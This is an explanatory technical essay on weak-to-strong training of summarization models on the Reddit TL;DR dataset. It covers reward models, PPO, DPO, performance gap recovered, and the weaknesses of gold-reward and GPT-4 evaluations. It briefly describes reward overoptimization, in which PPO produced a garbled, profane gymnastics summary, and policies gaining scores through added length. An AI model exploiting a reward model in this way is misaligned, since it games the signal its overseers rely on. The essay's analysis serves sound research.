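# Weak labels and weak reward models for training summarization models

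## The task, the data and the weak-to-strong setup

Weak-to-strong training means training a large language model on feedback from a smaller, less capable one. In summarization, the small model (the weak supervisor) supplies judgments, scores or texts, and the large model (the strong student) learns from them to write summaries. Researchers study this setup because labels from a small model cost far less than labels from people, and because it serves as a test case for a problem that may come later, when people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Much of the work on summaries uses a collection of Reddit posts called TL;DR, internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read".

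### One post, two summaries

One of these posts comes from a forum on wedding planning. The writer's mother left when she was 14. On Friday she will look at wedding dresses with her future mother-in-law, and she fears she will break down in the shop and cause offense. She also has trouble with her bridal party because the friend she wants as maid of honor lives out of state and her sister feels entitled to the role.

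Summary A begins "I'm having doubts about whether or not to try on wedding dresses" and adds that she doubts her bridal party can get things done. In Summary B, a single sentence, she expects to become a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), four labelers chose A from this pair and three chose B. The researchers judged A inaccurate, because the woman never says she has doubts about trying on dresses, and B accurate but missing the general sense of the post. They picked the pair from ten on which labelers had disagreed, so it is harder than most.

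The labelers' instructions list six qualities of a good summary (essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision, style) and give more weight to those near the top. They offer no fixed rule for trading one quality against another, so two careful readers can follow them and still choose different summaries. Across the training data, labelers agreed with each other 72% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from random choices. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) reports that in an earlier OpenAI project, the researchers chose the same best option out of four only about 60% of the time. It describes such questions as lacking "unambiguous ground truth".

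A preference label records one person's judgment of which of two summaries is better, not a definitive answer. A weak supervisor that reproduced one labeler's choices perfectly would still disagree with another labeler on more than a quarter of the pairs. When a weak supervisor disagrees with the human label, the human label is not always the better one.

### The TL;DR dataset

Stiennon and colleagues started with about 3 million Reddit posts, each with a short summary by its author. They removed nearly 20,000 duplicates, kept only posts from forums that a general reader can follow, and dropped posts on subjects such as suicide and posts longer than 512 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). That left 287,790 posts. Because length affects judgments of quality, they then kept only posts whose summaries ran between 24 and 48 tokens, which left 123,169. They held out about 5% of these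 for validation. Roughly two thirds of the posts concern relationships, so the dataset is a narrow sample of what people might want summarized.

The reference summaries, which a model learns to imitate, are the ones Reddit users wrote for their own posts. They are ordinary Reddit writing, and a model can write better ones, since labelers preferred the summaries of models trained on human feedback.

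The data also includes 64,832 human comparisons between two summaries of the same post. About 80 contractors worked on the project, according to OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. Before reading a post, labelers wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. They then read the post and marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were. Most pairs have a label from only one person.

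The candidate summaries came from several kinds of writer:

- the authors of the posts
- models of 750 million to 6.7 billion parameters, trained to imitate the authors
- "best-of-N" selection, in which a model writes between 8 and 512 summaries and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one
- models of 1.3 billion parameters that had already gone through reinforcement learning on human feedback.

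By the paper's counts, about 28,000 of the roughly 65,000 pairs compare an author's summary with a model's. Nearly 27,000 others compare two summaries from the same model, and these can be very close. Agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient labelers on the hardest kind of pair, two varied samples from a single model trained with reinforcement learning, to about 85% for the best labelers on the easiest kind.

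Not all later papers use exactly this set. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) reports 92,000 training pairs from TL;DR after filtering, compared with 64,832 in the 2020 paper, and does not explain the difference. Papers that report results on "TL;DR" may therefore use different pairs.

### How a model learns from summaries and comparisons

In the formulas that recur throughout this field, $x$ is a post, $y$ is a summary, and $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that a model assigns to the summary given the post.

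Training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on reference summaries:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\sum_t \log \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to make each next token $y_t$ of the reference summary more probable, given the post and the tokens before it. The resulting model is the baseline against which researchers usually measure later gains. Stiennon and colleagues point out that the loss does not distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a different synonym, and that it rewards copying bad reference summaries as well as good ones.

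Comparisons carry other information, and the standard way to extract it is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into odds. A reward model gives each summary a score $r(x,y)$, and the formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a person prefers the first:

$$p(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

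Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 1 gives 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 88%. To build a reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took an SFT model, added an output that produces a single number, and trained it on the human comparisons with the loss

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)\big]$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred summary and $y^-$ the rejected one. Only gaps enter the loss. Adding the same constant to every score for a given post changes nothing, so a score means little except beside another score for the same post.

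The next step is reinforcement learning. The model writes a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjusts the writer so that high-scoring summaries become more likely. The objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The training objective rises with the reward model's score and falls as the summarization model's probabilities move away from those of its supervised fine-tuned (SFT) baseline. KL divergence measures this distance, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. Without such a penalty, training can drift toward texts unlike any the reward model learned from, where its scores mean little. OpenAI gives the example of a post by a 28-year-old who wonders whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. Optimizing too hard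 for the score produced a summary that opens "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and contains profanity near the end.

This procedure is expensive. For a model of 6.7 billion parameters it took about 320 GPU-days. It also depends on a good reward model, and the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a poorly trained one can greatly affect what the writer learns. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, skips both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The derivation starts from the fact that the objective above has an exact solution for any reward $r$:

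$$\pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The best possible writer is the SFT baseline with good summaries scaled up and bad ones scaled down. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. It runs over every possible summary of the post, which makes it too expensive to compute in practice. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

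Since $Z(x)$ depends on the post alone, it cancels when Bradley-Terry subtracts the scores of two summaries of the same post. What remains is a loss in the writer's own probabilities:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training raises the probability of the preferred summary relative to the rejected one, each measured against the SFT baseline. Suppose $\beta=0.5$, the value Tao and Li used on TL;DR. If training doubles the probability of the preferred summary and halves that of the rejected one, the expression inside $\sigma$ equals $\log 2$, and under the model there is a two-in-three chance that a reader favors the preferred summary.

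The implicit reward is $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Any model trained with DPO can therefore score texts as well as write them, and several weak-to-strong methods use these scores.

DPO gives more weight to pairs that the student's implicit reward ranks in the opposite order from the label. When the labels are correct, this focuses training on the student's mistakes. But when a weak supervisor mislabels a pair that the student already ranks correctly, the extra weight pushes the student harder in the wrong direction.

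### The weak-to-strong experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, set out the experiment that later studies adapt. Their concern was future AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check, and they replaced the overmatched human with an overmatched model. The experiment trains three models:

1. The weak supervisor is a small pretrained model, fine-tuned on true labels. It then labels a set of examples that it has not seen.
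2. The strong student is a large pretrained model, fine-tuned on the weak supervisor's labels, mistakes included.
3. A second copy of the large model learns from true labels and shows what the large model can do with good supervision.

There is an argument on each side about what the student should learn. Its training target is the weak supervisor's output, so it might simply copy the errors. Yet a large pretrained model may already represent the task well, in which case the weak labels only have to point it to the right task and need not teach a new skill. To express where a student lands between those outcomes, the paper defines the performance gap recovered (PGR):

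$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak supervisor}}{\text{strong model on true labels}-\text{weak supervisor}}$$

In a hypothetical case, the weak supervisor scores 60% on a test, the student scores 66%, and the strong model trained on true labels scores 80%. The student has gained 6 of a possible 20 points, so its PGR is 0.3. PGR is 0 if the student only matches its supervisor and 1 if it matches the strong model trained on true labels.

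PGR needs careful interpretation when applied to summarization. If the two reference models differ by only 2 points, a random error of 1 point in the student's score shifts PGR by 0.5. The "true" labels on TL;DR are also the human judgments described above, which can disagree with each other, so a strong model trained on them does not set an upper limit on the student's score, and PGR can exceed 1. PGR also requires all three models to perform the same task. A weak reward model only scores summaries, and its accuracy at choosing between two of them is not measured on the same scale as the quality of the summaries a student writes.

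Burns and colleagues did not face that last difficulty, because none of their students wrote summaries. They used 22 language datasets recast as yes-or-no classification, chess puzzles in which the model gives the best first move, and the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models. The chess task requires generating text, but each puzzle has one best move. In reward modeling, where students usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap, the researchers measured the reward model's accuracy but did not use its scores to train a model to generate text. The first version of the paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), includes fine-tuning the student to generate text from the comparison data, but as a preliminary step to make it a better reward model.

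The later paper *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) keeps part of this setup. It trains the same three models on preference data, and the student is again a reward model that outputs a single number. Tao and Li say a new study is needed because language generation has a far larger space of possible outputs than classification, and because accuracy on preference labels is a doubtful measure when the labels are noisy.

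### Four ways to supervise a summarizer

A weak model can hand its supervision to a student that writes summaries in four main ways.

In the weak-to-strong setup, a small model learns to choose between two existing summaries from a modest set of human comparisons. It then labels a larger set, and the student trains on those labels with DPO. Tao and Li use a small model that has also been trained with DPO and ranks summaries by implicit reward. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, replace the small model's last layer with one that outputs a single score and train the model on the Bradley-Terry loss. Both papers test on TL;DR. The small model need not be able to write the summaries it compares. The weak supervisors in these papers include one with 125 million parameters, while the models that generated the TL;DR candidates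 had between 750 million and 6.7 billion. A student can therefore improve because of good labels or good candidate texts, so a fair test has to keep the texts fixed while changing the labels.

The small model can also serve as the reward model in reinforcement learning, scoring new summaries as the student writes them. In their main experiments, Stiennon and colleagues gave the reward model and the student the same number of parameters. Using a smaller reward model with a large student makes their method weak-to-strong. The scores must then be accurate on summaries that the student produces during training, which may differ from anything in the reward model's training data.

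The change in a weak model's probabilities during training can also guide a strong model. The reward for a text is the log-ratio of the probabilities the small model gives it after and before preference training or reinforcement learning. This separates what the small model learned in that training from how it already wrote, so the strong student need not pick up its generally clumsy writing. *Allspark* (2026) lists several recent versions. Direct-OPD updates the student's parameters, using the ratio as a reward on texts the student generates. Weak-to-strong search leaves the large model unchanged and steers its output during generation with the difference between a tuned and an untuned small model.

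Finally, the weak model can write summaries for the student to imitate. The student is trained by ordinary supervised fine-tuning on these summaries instead of the ones Reddit users wrote, without comparisons or rewards. This is the simplest arrangement, and it ties the student most closely to the weak model's writing. The loss is lowest when the student gives every summary the same probability as the weak model does, including flawed summaries, so the student can write better than the weak model only by imitating it imperfectly.

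## How summary quality and gains are measured

There is no single correct summary of a text, so researchers evaluating a student trained in any of these four ways have to choose how to score or judge its summaries and what to compare them with. Papers on TL;DR differ in both choices, so "outperforms" can mean quite different things from one paper to the next.

### Better than what?

Many studies score summaries with a gold reward model, a separate reward model whose scores they treat as the truth. Suppose one gives these average scores to five sets of summaries of the same posts (the numbers are invented):

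| Writer | Average gold reward |
|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.8 |
| Reddit users (the reference summaries) | 1.2 |
| Student's SFT baseline | 2.0 |
| Student after training on weak labels | 2.4 |
| Human-label model | 2.7 |

Preference training improved the student by 0.4 over its own SFT baseline. The student trails the human-label model by 0.3 because it was trained on weak labels instead of human ones. It leads the weak supervisor by 1.6, but the SFT baseline already led by 1.2, so most of that lead comes from something other than preference training, such as the student's size and pretraining. The student also beats the reference summaries, but those are easy to beat.

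Afzali and colleagues mainly compare the student with its SFT baseline, and Tao and Li compare it with the model trained on human labels. Stiennon and colleagues compared model summaries with the reference summaries. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reinforcement learning paper with TL;DR among its tasks, does the same.

Neither weak-to-strong paper reports scores for summaries written by the supervisor. The closest evidence comes from Tao and Li's dialogue experiments. For each prompt, they measured how similar a model's answer was to the answer people had chosen, then checked how well these similarity scores correlated between models. The student's scores correlated somewhat more closely with the human-label model's ($R^2=0.58$) than with its supervisor's ($R^2=0.49$). This suggests that the student was not simply copying its supervisor, but it does not show whose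 answers were better. In Afzali and colleagues' design, the supervisor outputs only a score, so a separate small model would have to write summaries to compare with the student's.

In both papers, the researchers fine-tune the student on the summaries that the weak supervisor preferred before starting DPO. The SFT baseline has therefore already received some weak supervision, and a comparison with it leaves out whatever the student gained from that fine-tuning.

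### Word overlap and human readers

ROUGE, the traditional automatic measure for summaries, counts the words and word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary, so it gives little credit for paraphrases. In one TL;DR post, a 20-year-old asks for tips before a first date. His own summary calls him "terrified", while a model trained on human feedback wrote "a bit nervous and excited", and ROUGE finds no match. ROUGE also counts overlap with a poor reference as much as overlap with a good one.

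Stiennon and colleagues checked how often labelers preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score. They did so for about 57% of pairs from the supervised models and about 50% of pairs from the human-feedback model, the rate expected by chance. The human-feedback models had slightly lower ROUGE scores than the supervised models, although labelers preferred their summaries. ROUGE also makes a poor training target. When the researchers generated many summaries and kept the one with the highest ROUGE score, quality peaked early and at a much lower level than when they selected with a reward model.

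Human comparison is the most direct measure of summary quality. Labelers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the reference summaries 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times its size. In a separate test, they rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. A summary with any statement absent from the post, however small, could score at most 5 for accuracy. Unlike a single preference, these ratings show which aspects of quality improved. The human-feedback models improved on every dimension, and most on coverage.

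Human comparisons become less reliable as summaries improve. Two labelers agreed on 71% of pairs from the 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model but only about 60% of pairs from the human-feedback model of the same size, with a standard error of 6 points. Labelers' standards can also drift during a long project. To check for this, the researchers kept including pairs of supervised and reference summaries, and the preference rate stayed roughly constant.

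Human evaluation is slow and expensive. On TL;DR, Tao and Li and Afzali and colleagues judge their trained students entirely with other models.

### Mean gold reward and gold reward accuracy

The mean gold reward is the average score that the gold reward model assigns to the student's summaries of the posts in a test set. It is useful only for comparing models on the same posts.

The mean is sensitive to a few very bad outputs. If one in twenty of a model's summaries is broken and scores 8 points lower than it otherwise would, the mean falls by 0.4. A second model that never produces broken summaries, but is otherwise no better, then appears to have a solid advantage.

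Gold reward accuracy (GRA), the main measure in Afzali and colleagues' paper, counts wins and ignores their size:

$$\text{GRA}=\frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[g(x_i,y_i^{\text{student}})>g(x_i,y_i^{\text{SFT}})\big]$$

Here $g$ is the gold reward model, $N$ is the number of test posts, and the bracket is 1 when the student's summary scores higher than its SFT baseline's and 0 otherwise. A GRA of 50 means the student wins half the time, so by this measure preference training has not helped. A GRA below 50 means training has made the summaries worse more often than better.

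GRA does not rank students of different sizes. In this invented example, a small and a large student each summarize five posts:

| Post | Small, SFT baseline | Small, trained | Large, SFT baseline | Large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 3 | −3.0 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Mean | 0.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 | 3.14 |

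The small student beats its baseline on four posts out of five, for a GRA of 80. The large student beats its own baseline on only three, for a GRA of 60, but its summaries score higher than the small student's on every post. Afzali and colleagues warn that a stronger baseline leaves less room for improvement, so a larger model can have a lower GRA and still write better summaries.

The GRAs for weak and human labels are not directly comparable because each trained model is measured against a different baseline. The human-label model's baseline is fine-tuned on the summaries that people preferred, while the weak-label student's baseline is fine-tuned on the summaries that the weak supervisor chose. For example, if both trained models write summaries that score 2.0 on some post, and the baselines score 2.1 for human labels and 1.9 for weak labels, the weak-label student gets a win and the human-label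 model gets a loss, even though their summaries are equally good. If weak labels produce a poorer baseline, they make a high GRA easier to reach.

Comparing the two trained models directly avoids this. Afzali and colleagues do this for a 7-billion-parameter student trained with CW-DPO, their version of WS-DPO that gives more weight to pairs where the weak supervisor is more confident. On TL;DR and three dialogue datasets, it scored higher than the human-label model on more than half of the prompts. They report no such comparison for WS-DPO. Tao and Li's mean gold rewards also score the weak-label and human-label models on the same scale.

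Small differences in GRA mean little. With 500 test posts, the choice of posts alone gives a GRA near 50 a standard error of about 2.2 points. Afzali and colleagues trained each model once, then scored the models in their main comparison on three separate parts of the test set. On TL;DR, the standard deviation across the parts ranged from 0.3 to 5.3 points. These figures do not capture any variation between training runs. For one CW-DPO student, the paper reports a GRA of 56.6 in the main results but an average of 53.9 over the three parts, and it does not explain the difference.

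### The gold reward model's own training

Both weak-to-strong studies score TL;DR summaries with the same gold reward model, reward-model-deberta-v3-large-v2, from the open-source project OpenAssistant. Tao and Li describe it as the state of the art on this dataset and cite RewardBench, a public ranking of reward models. Neither they nor Afzali and colleagues name the data it was trained on, though Tao and Li do name the data for their dialogue evaluator. It is therefore unclear from the two papers whether the model was trained on the 2020 TL;DR comparisons, which also supply labels to the weak supervisor and the human-label model.

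If it did, a high score would still be informative, since the task is to write summaries that people similar to those labelers prefer. But the evaluator could not serve as an independent check. Any bias in the labels, such as a preference for longer summaries, could pass through the weak supervisor to the student, and separately to the evaluator, which would then give the student higher scores for it.

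Stiennon and colleagues trained two reward models of different sizes on the same comparisons and tested them on pairs of summaries from their human-feedback model. The reward models agreed with each other 71% of the time, but with labelers only 57% and 62% of the time. This suggests that both had learned something that the labelers' choices did not reflect.

Overlapping training data could distort the comparison between weak and human labels in either direction. A human label includes one person's momentary judgment, while a small model trained on thousands of labels smooths such judgments into general patterns. An evaluator trained on the same data would learn similar patterns, and might agree with the weak labels for that reason alone. But if its training data included the same labels given to the human-label model, it might favor that model. Neither paper tests which effect is larger.

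An evaluator is even less independent when it takes part in the training. *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) adds a refinement step in which this same OpenAssistant model flags unsatisfactory summaries, then measures win rates over the SFT model with both the OpenAssistant model and GPT-4. For a Llama-2-7B model trained with PPO, the step raised the win rate by 11.6 points under the OpenAssistant model and 4.1 under GPT-4. The gain was larger under the OpenAssistant model in three of the four cases tested and smaller in the fourth. The win rate rose under both evaluators in every case, so the gains are probably real, but the GPT-4 results are the safer estimate of their size.

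*West-of-N* (2024), a paper on generating preference data for reward models, partly addresses this problem by training a separate evaluator on the test set of human preferences. The evaluator shares no training examples with the reward model under study, though both models still learn the preferences of the same kind of labeler.

### Win rates under a model judge

Researchers can also use a general-purpose language model, usually GPT-4 in these papers, in place of a reward model. It reads a post and two summaries and picks the better one. The win rate is the share of posts on which it picks the student's summary. Such a judge can draw on knowledge from outside the TL;DR comparisons and follow written criteria. The win rate depends on those criteria, the order of the summaries, and the summary that the student's is compared with.

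For TL;DR, Afzali and colleagues ask GPT-4 which of two summaries is more "accurate, concise, faithful to the post, and helpful for the reader". They describe the results as win rates against the SFT baseline. But in their printed prompt, Summary A is a field named "predict" and Summary B is a field named "chosen", which in preference data normally holds the summary that won the original comparison. The prompt alone doesn't show whether Summary B came from the dataset or the researchers put the baseline's outputs in that field.

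If the win rate is measured against the SFT baseline, it would have the same problem as GRA, because the weak-label and human-label models would be compared with different baselines. If it is measured against the dataset's summaries, the two models could be compared directly, but the win rate would no longer show what preference training added.

The printed prompt also always puts the student's summary first. If GPT-4 tends to favor one position, every win rate shifts in the same direction. Judging each pair in both orders would reveal such a bias. The bias matters less when comparing two students, since it affects both in the same way.

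GPT-4 is also inconsistent on close pairs. Tao and Li asked it ten times about each of 200 pairs of dialogue answers. On average, it gave its more common verdict 84% of the time for pairs on which the weak supervisor and the human labeler agreed, and 66% for pairs on which they disagreed; an even split would be 50%. They used GPT-4 to compare trained students on 100 dialogue prompts but not on summaries, so their TL;DR result depends on the gold reward model alone. They repeated the dialogue evaluation with two other gold reward models and reached the same conclusion, but report no such check for TL;DR.

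Reward models and GPT-4 can also rank methods differently. In *Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment*, the OpenAssistant model scored PPO above ReMax, another reinforcement learning algorithm, when the student was Pythia-2.8B, but below it when the student was Llama-2-7B. GPT-4 reversed the order both times, although by less than a point. *RED* (2024), a paper on assigning rewards to individual tokens, shows a larger disagreement on TL;DR. Two of its methods had similar reward scores, 0.222 and 0.205, but their GPT-4 win rates were 65.5% and 52%. Results that hold under both kinds of evaluator therefore deserve more confidence.

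### Three summaries from a trained student

To illustrate improved alignment, Afzali and colleagues give three TL;DR examples, each with a summary by a CW-DPO student and one by its SFT baseline. They selected the examples, so these cannot show how common any pattern is, but they do show what the gold reward model rewards.

In one post, someone wonders whether to tell a 17-year-old friend that her boyfriend made out with an ex while the couple were broken up. The baseline's entire output is a repeated instruction, "You are an assistant specialized in summarizing user-generated content." It scores −3.45. The student's summary scores 4.76 despite containing errors. It refers to the boyfriend's "recent infidelity", although the couple had separated at the time. The post says he made out with his ex and "possibly had sex", but the summary mentions only the sex, as an allegation. It also calls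 the couple's argument brief, although the post describes only the breakup as short.

In another post, someone asks how to contest a ticket for open alcohol containers in a car. The baseline again repeats its instructions and copies the whole post, scoring 0.63. The student's summary reads well and scores 8.29, the highest of the three, but it describes the officer as searching the car for open containers. In the post, the officer drew his gun because of an airsoft gun in the car, then searched the car and found open bottles. The post doesn't mention that he was looking for alcohol, and the reason for the search could matter in court.

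The baseline did write a proper summary of the remaining post, in which a 23-year-old woman no longer trusts her partner. In about 40 words, it gives both ages, the broken trust, her question about a "no-privacy" rule and her wish for other ideas. The student's version scores 5.30 and addresses her as a counselor might, with "It seems like you've been struggling with trust issues". It is about 60 words long, the same length as the body of the post. The baseline's summary looks better by the 2020 labelers' criteria, which include concision and matching the style of the post.

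A baseline that sometimes fails completely can raise GRA a great deal. Let $f$ be the share of posts on which it repeats its instructions, and suppose that the student always wins those and wins half of the rest:

$$\text{GRA}=100f+50(1-f)$$

If the baseline's failure rate $f$ is 0.2, GRA is 60, which is within the range that Afzali and colleagues report for TL;DR. A student could reach that figure by learning to attempt the task every time, even if its summaries were no better than the baseline's successful ones. The paper does not report $f$, so the size of this effect is unknown.

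### Length

The student's summary of the boyfriend post is about 100 words long, and the post itself is about 120. Longer summaries can include more of a post, and both people and reward models tend to give higher scores to summaries that cover more. Part of a measured gain may therefore come from added length, which a user could get by asking for a longer summary.

Stiennon and colleagues faced this problem even though their task limited summaries to 48 tokens, because their human-feedback models learned to write longer ones within the limit. To separate length from other differences, they fitted a logistic regression to the human comparisons, using the identity of the two writers and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In symbols:

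$$\log\frac{p(A\succ B)}{1-p(A\succ B)}=a_A-a_B+b\,\log\frac{\text{length}_A}{\text{length}_B}$$

The terms $a_A$ and $a_B$ represent the strength of each writer, and $b$ represents the effect of length. Setting the length term to zero estimates how often people would prefer A if both summaries were equally long. This correction lowered the preference for the human-feedback models over the reference summaries by about 5 percentage points, but labelers would still have preferred the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries about 65% of the time. Length explained roughly a third of that model's advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

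The researchers' reward models favored longer summaries more than people did. The researchers asked labelers to improve existing summaries with small edits, then tested whether other labelers and the reward models preferred the edited versions. When the edit made the summary longer, people and the larger reward model both preferred it about 89% of the time. When the edit made it shorter, people still preferred it 76% of the time, but the larger reward model did so only 66% of the time. The reward models also had other weaknesses. For example, on posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, the smaller reward model usually preferred the reference summary with "What should I do?" added at the end.

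Such effects could be much larger in the weak-to-strong studies, which allow longer outputs. Tao and Li allow up to 256 tokens and Afzali and colleagues up to 512, while *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* sets a limit of 50, close to the original task. Neither weak-to-strong paper reports a length-controlled comparison on TL;DR. If their gold reward model was trained on the 2020 comparisons, its training data contained mostly short summaries, and its scores for 100-word summaries are extrapolations.

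Researchers can also instruct the judge to ignore length. *BRAIn* (2024), a paper on training language models from feedback, includes such an instruction in its prompt for judging Reddit summaries. Afzali and colleagues list concision among the criteria in their TL;DR prompt but give no such instruction, and in their dialogue prompt, Tao and Li explicitly ask GPT-4 to rate the "level of detail". An instruction is easy to add, but the judge may not follow it. Capping every model's output at the same length, or applying the 2020 regression to the judge's verdicts, would test whether a student's advantage depends on writing longer summaries.

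## How a small model is trained to judge summaries, and how often it is right

Both weak-to-strong studies on TL;DR train the weak supervisor on one part of the human comparisons and use it to label the rest. Tao and Li put 46,000 pairs in each part, while Afzali and colleagues train on 30% and label the other 70%. The two studies build the supervisor differently.

### Two designs for the weak supervisor

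Tao and Li keep the small model as an ordinary text generator. On TL;DR they use OPT-125M, which has 125 million parameters. They train it in two steps:

1. They fine-tune it on the preferred summary from each labeled pair and save a copy of the result.
2. They train it further with DPO on the labeled pairs, using the saved copy as the reference.

A summary's implicit reward is the total change DPO made to the log-probabilities of its tokens, multiplied by $\beta$. In each new pair, the summary with the higher reward is labeled as preferred. This leaves the model's architecture unchanged, but each pair requires four calculations because both the trained model and the saved copy have to process both summaries.

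Afzali and colleagues replace a language model's last layer, which normally produces a probability for every possible next token, with one that produces a single number as a score. They then train the whole model on the Bradley-Terry loss for five passes through the labeled data. The summary with the higher score becomes the preferred one. The model can no longer generate text, and its training has no constraint keeping it close to an earlier version of itself.

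This is essentially the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues, except that they started from a model that had already learned to write TL;DR summaries, while Afzali and colleagues start from a pretrained one. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) describe an open reproduction of the 2020 project in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*. The new layer produces a number at every token, but they keep only the one at the marker that ends the summary, because the loss never used the others. For one summary ending in "leave me alone?", the number was −4.87 at the first word and 0.65 at the end marker, so the summary's score was 0.65.

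Afzali and colleagues also tried a model that takes both summaries as one input and outputs a preference between them. Its preference can change when the order of the summaries is swapped, and the researchers had to discard more training pairs because the input was longer. Student models trained on its labels did worse than those trained on labels from scoring each summary separately.

### One pair, labeled both ways

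Take the two summaries of the wedding-dress post, A (doubts about trying on dresses) and B (the "blubbering baby"). The numbers here are invented:

| | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability after fine-tuning | −92.0 | −55.0 |
| Log-probability after DPO | −90.4 | −54.6 |
| Change | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| Implicit reward with $\beta=0.5$ | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Score from a single-number output | 1.3 | 0.4 |

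The implicit reward puts A ahead by 0.6, which the Bradley-Terry model converts into a 65% chance that a person prefers A. The single-number score puts A ahead by 0.9, or a 71% chance. Both methods label A as the better summary, as did four of the seven human labelers. WS-DPO passes only the label to the student, so a 51% preference and a 99% preference have the same effect. Afzali and colleagues use confidence weights to account for the size of the lead.

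Without the subtraction, B would score higher in the first method. B is far more probable than A under both versions of the model because it is shorter, and every extra token lowers a text's probability. Stiennon and colleagues found that in pairs of summaries from their 6.7-billion-parameter supervised model, the more probable summary was the longer one only 26% of the time. Labelers preferred the more probable summary in 54% of pairs, hardly better than chance.

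### Agreement with human labels

Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes as weak supervisors, all with the single-number output, and measured how often their choices matched the human labels. The last two columns come from HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more harmless or more helpful of two chatbot answers.

| Parameters | TL;DR | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
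|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 60.7% | 63.5% | 63.2% |
| 1.5 billion | 61.0% | 65.9% | 64.7% |
| 3 billion | 61.6% | 66.6% | 65.3% |
| 7 billion | 62.9% | 67.1% | 67.2% |

On TL;DR, a model 14 times larger scores 2.2 points higher. Neither weak-to-strong paper reports the TL;DR accuracy of OPT-125M, the smallest weak supervisor both use on that dataset.

Since human labelers agree with each other on only 72% of TL;DR pairs, these figures need a realistic ceiling, which a rough calculation can supply. Suppose every pair has a consensus answer, and each labeler independently gives it with probability $q$. Two labelers then agree with probability

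$$q^2+(1-q)^2=0.72,\qquad\text{so } q\approx 0.83$$

A model that always gave the consensus answer would match a single label 83% of the time. By the same reasoning, a model that matches 61% of single labels gives the consensus answer about 67% of the time, and one that matches 62.9% does so about 69% of the time. These figures are approximate because real pairs vary in difficulty, but single labels clearly contain noise that averaging can remove. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%.

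All four models are well below the ceiling, which makes it hard to accept Afzali and colleagues' suggestion that size matters little because choosing between two texts is a fairly simple decision. Other reward models have done better on TL;DR. *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) collects figures from earlier work in which reward models disagreed with the reference labels on 21% to 27% of TL;DR pairs. Stiennon and colleagues trained seven reward models of 160 million to 13 billion parameters and gained about 1.8 points of accuracy with each doubling in size. At that rate, going from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters would add about 7 points.

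The training recipe may therefore be limiting the larger Qwen models. Stiennon and colleagues tried at least seven learning rates and several random seeds for their reward models, and trained on the comparisons only once. Five passes give a large model more opportunity to memorize individual labelers' quirks, though no experiment tests this explanation. The accuracy figures also depend on the test pairs. Stiennon and colleagues selected their reward models on labels that people gave with high confidence, which are easier to match. Huang and colleagues point out that the TL;DR validation set contains 241 pairings of summary writers, compared with 47 in the training set, and that this lowers measured accuracy.

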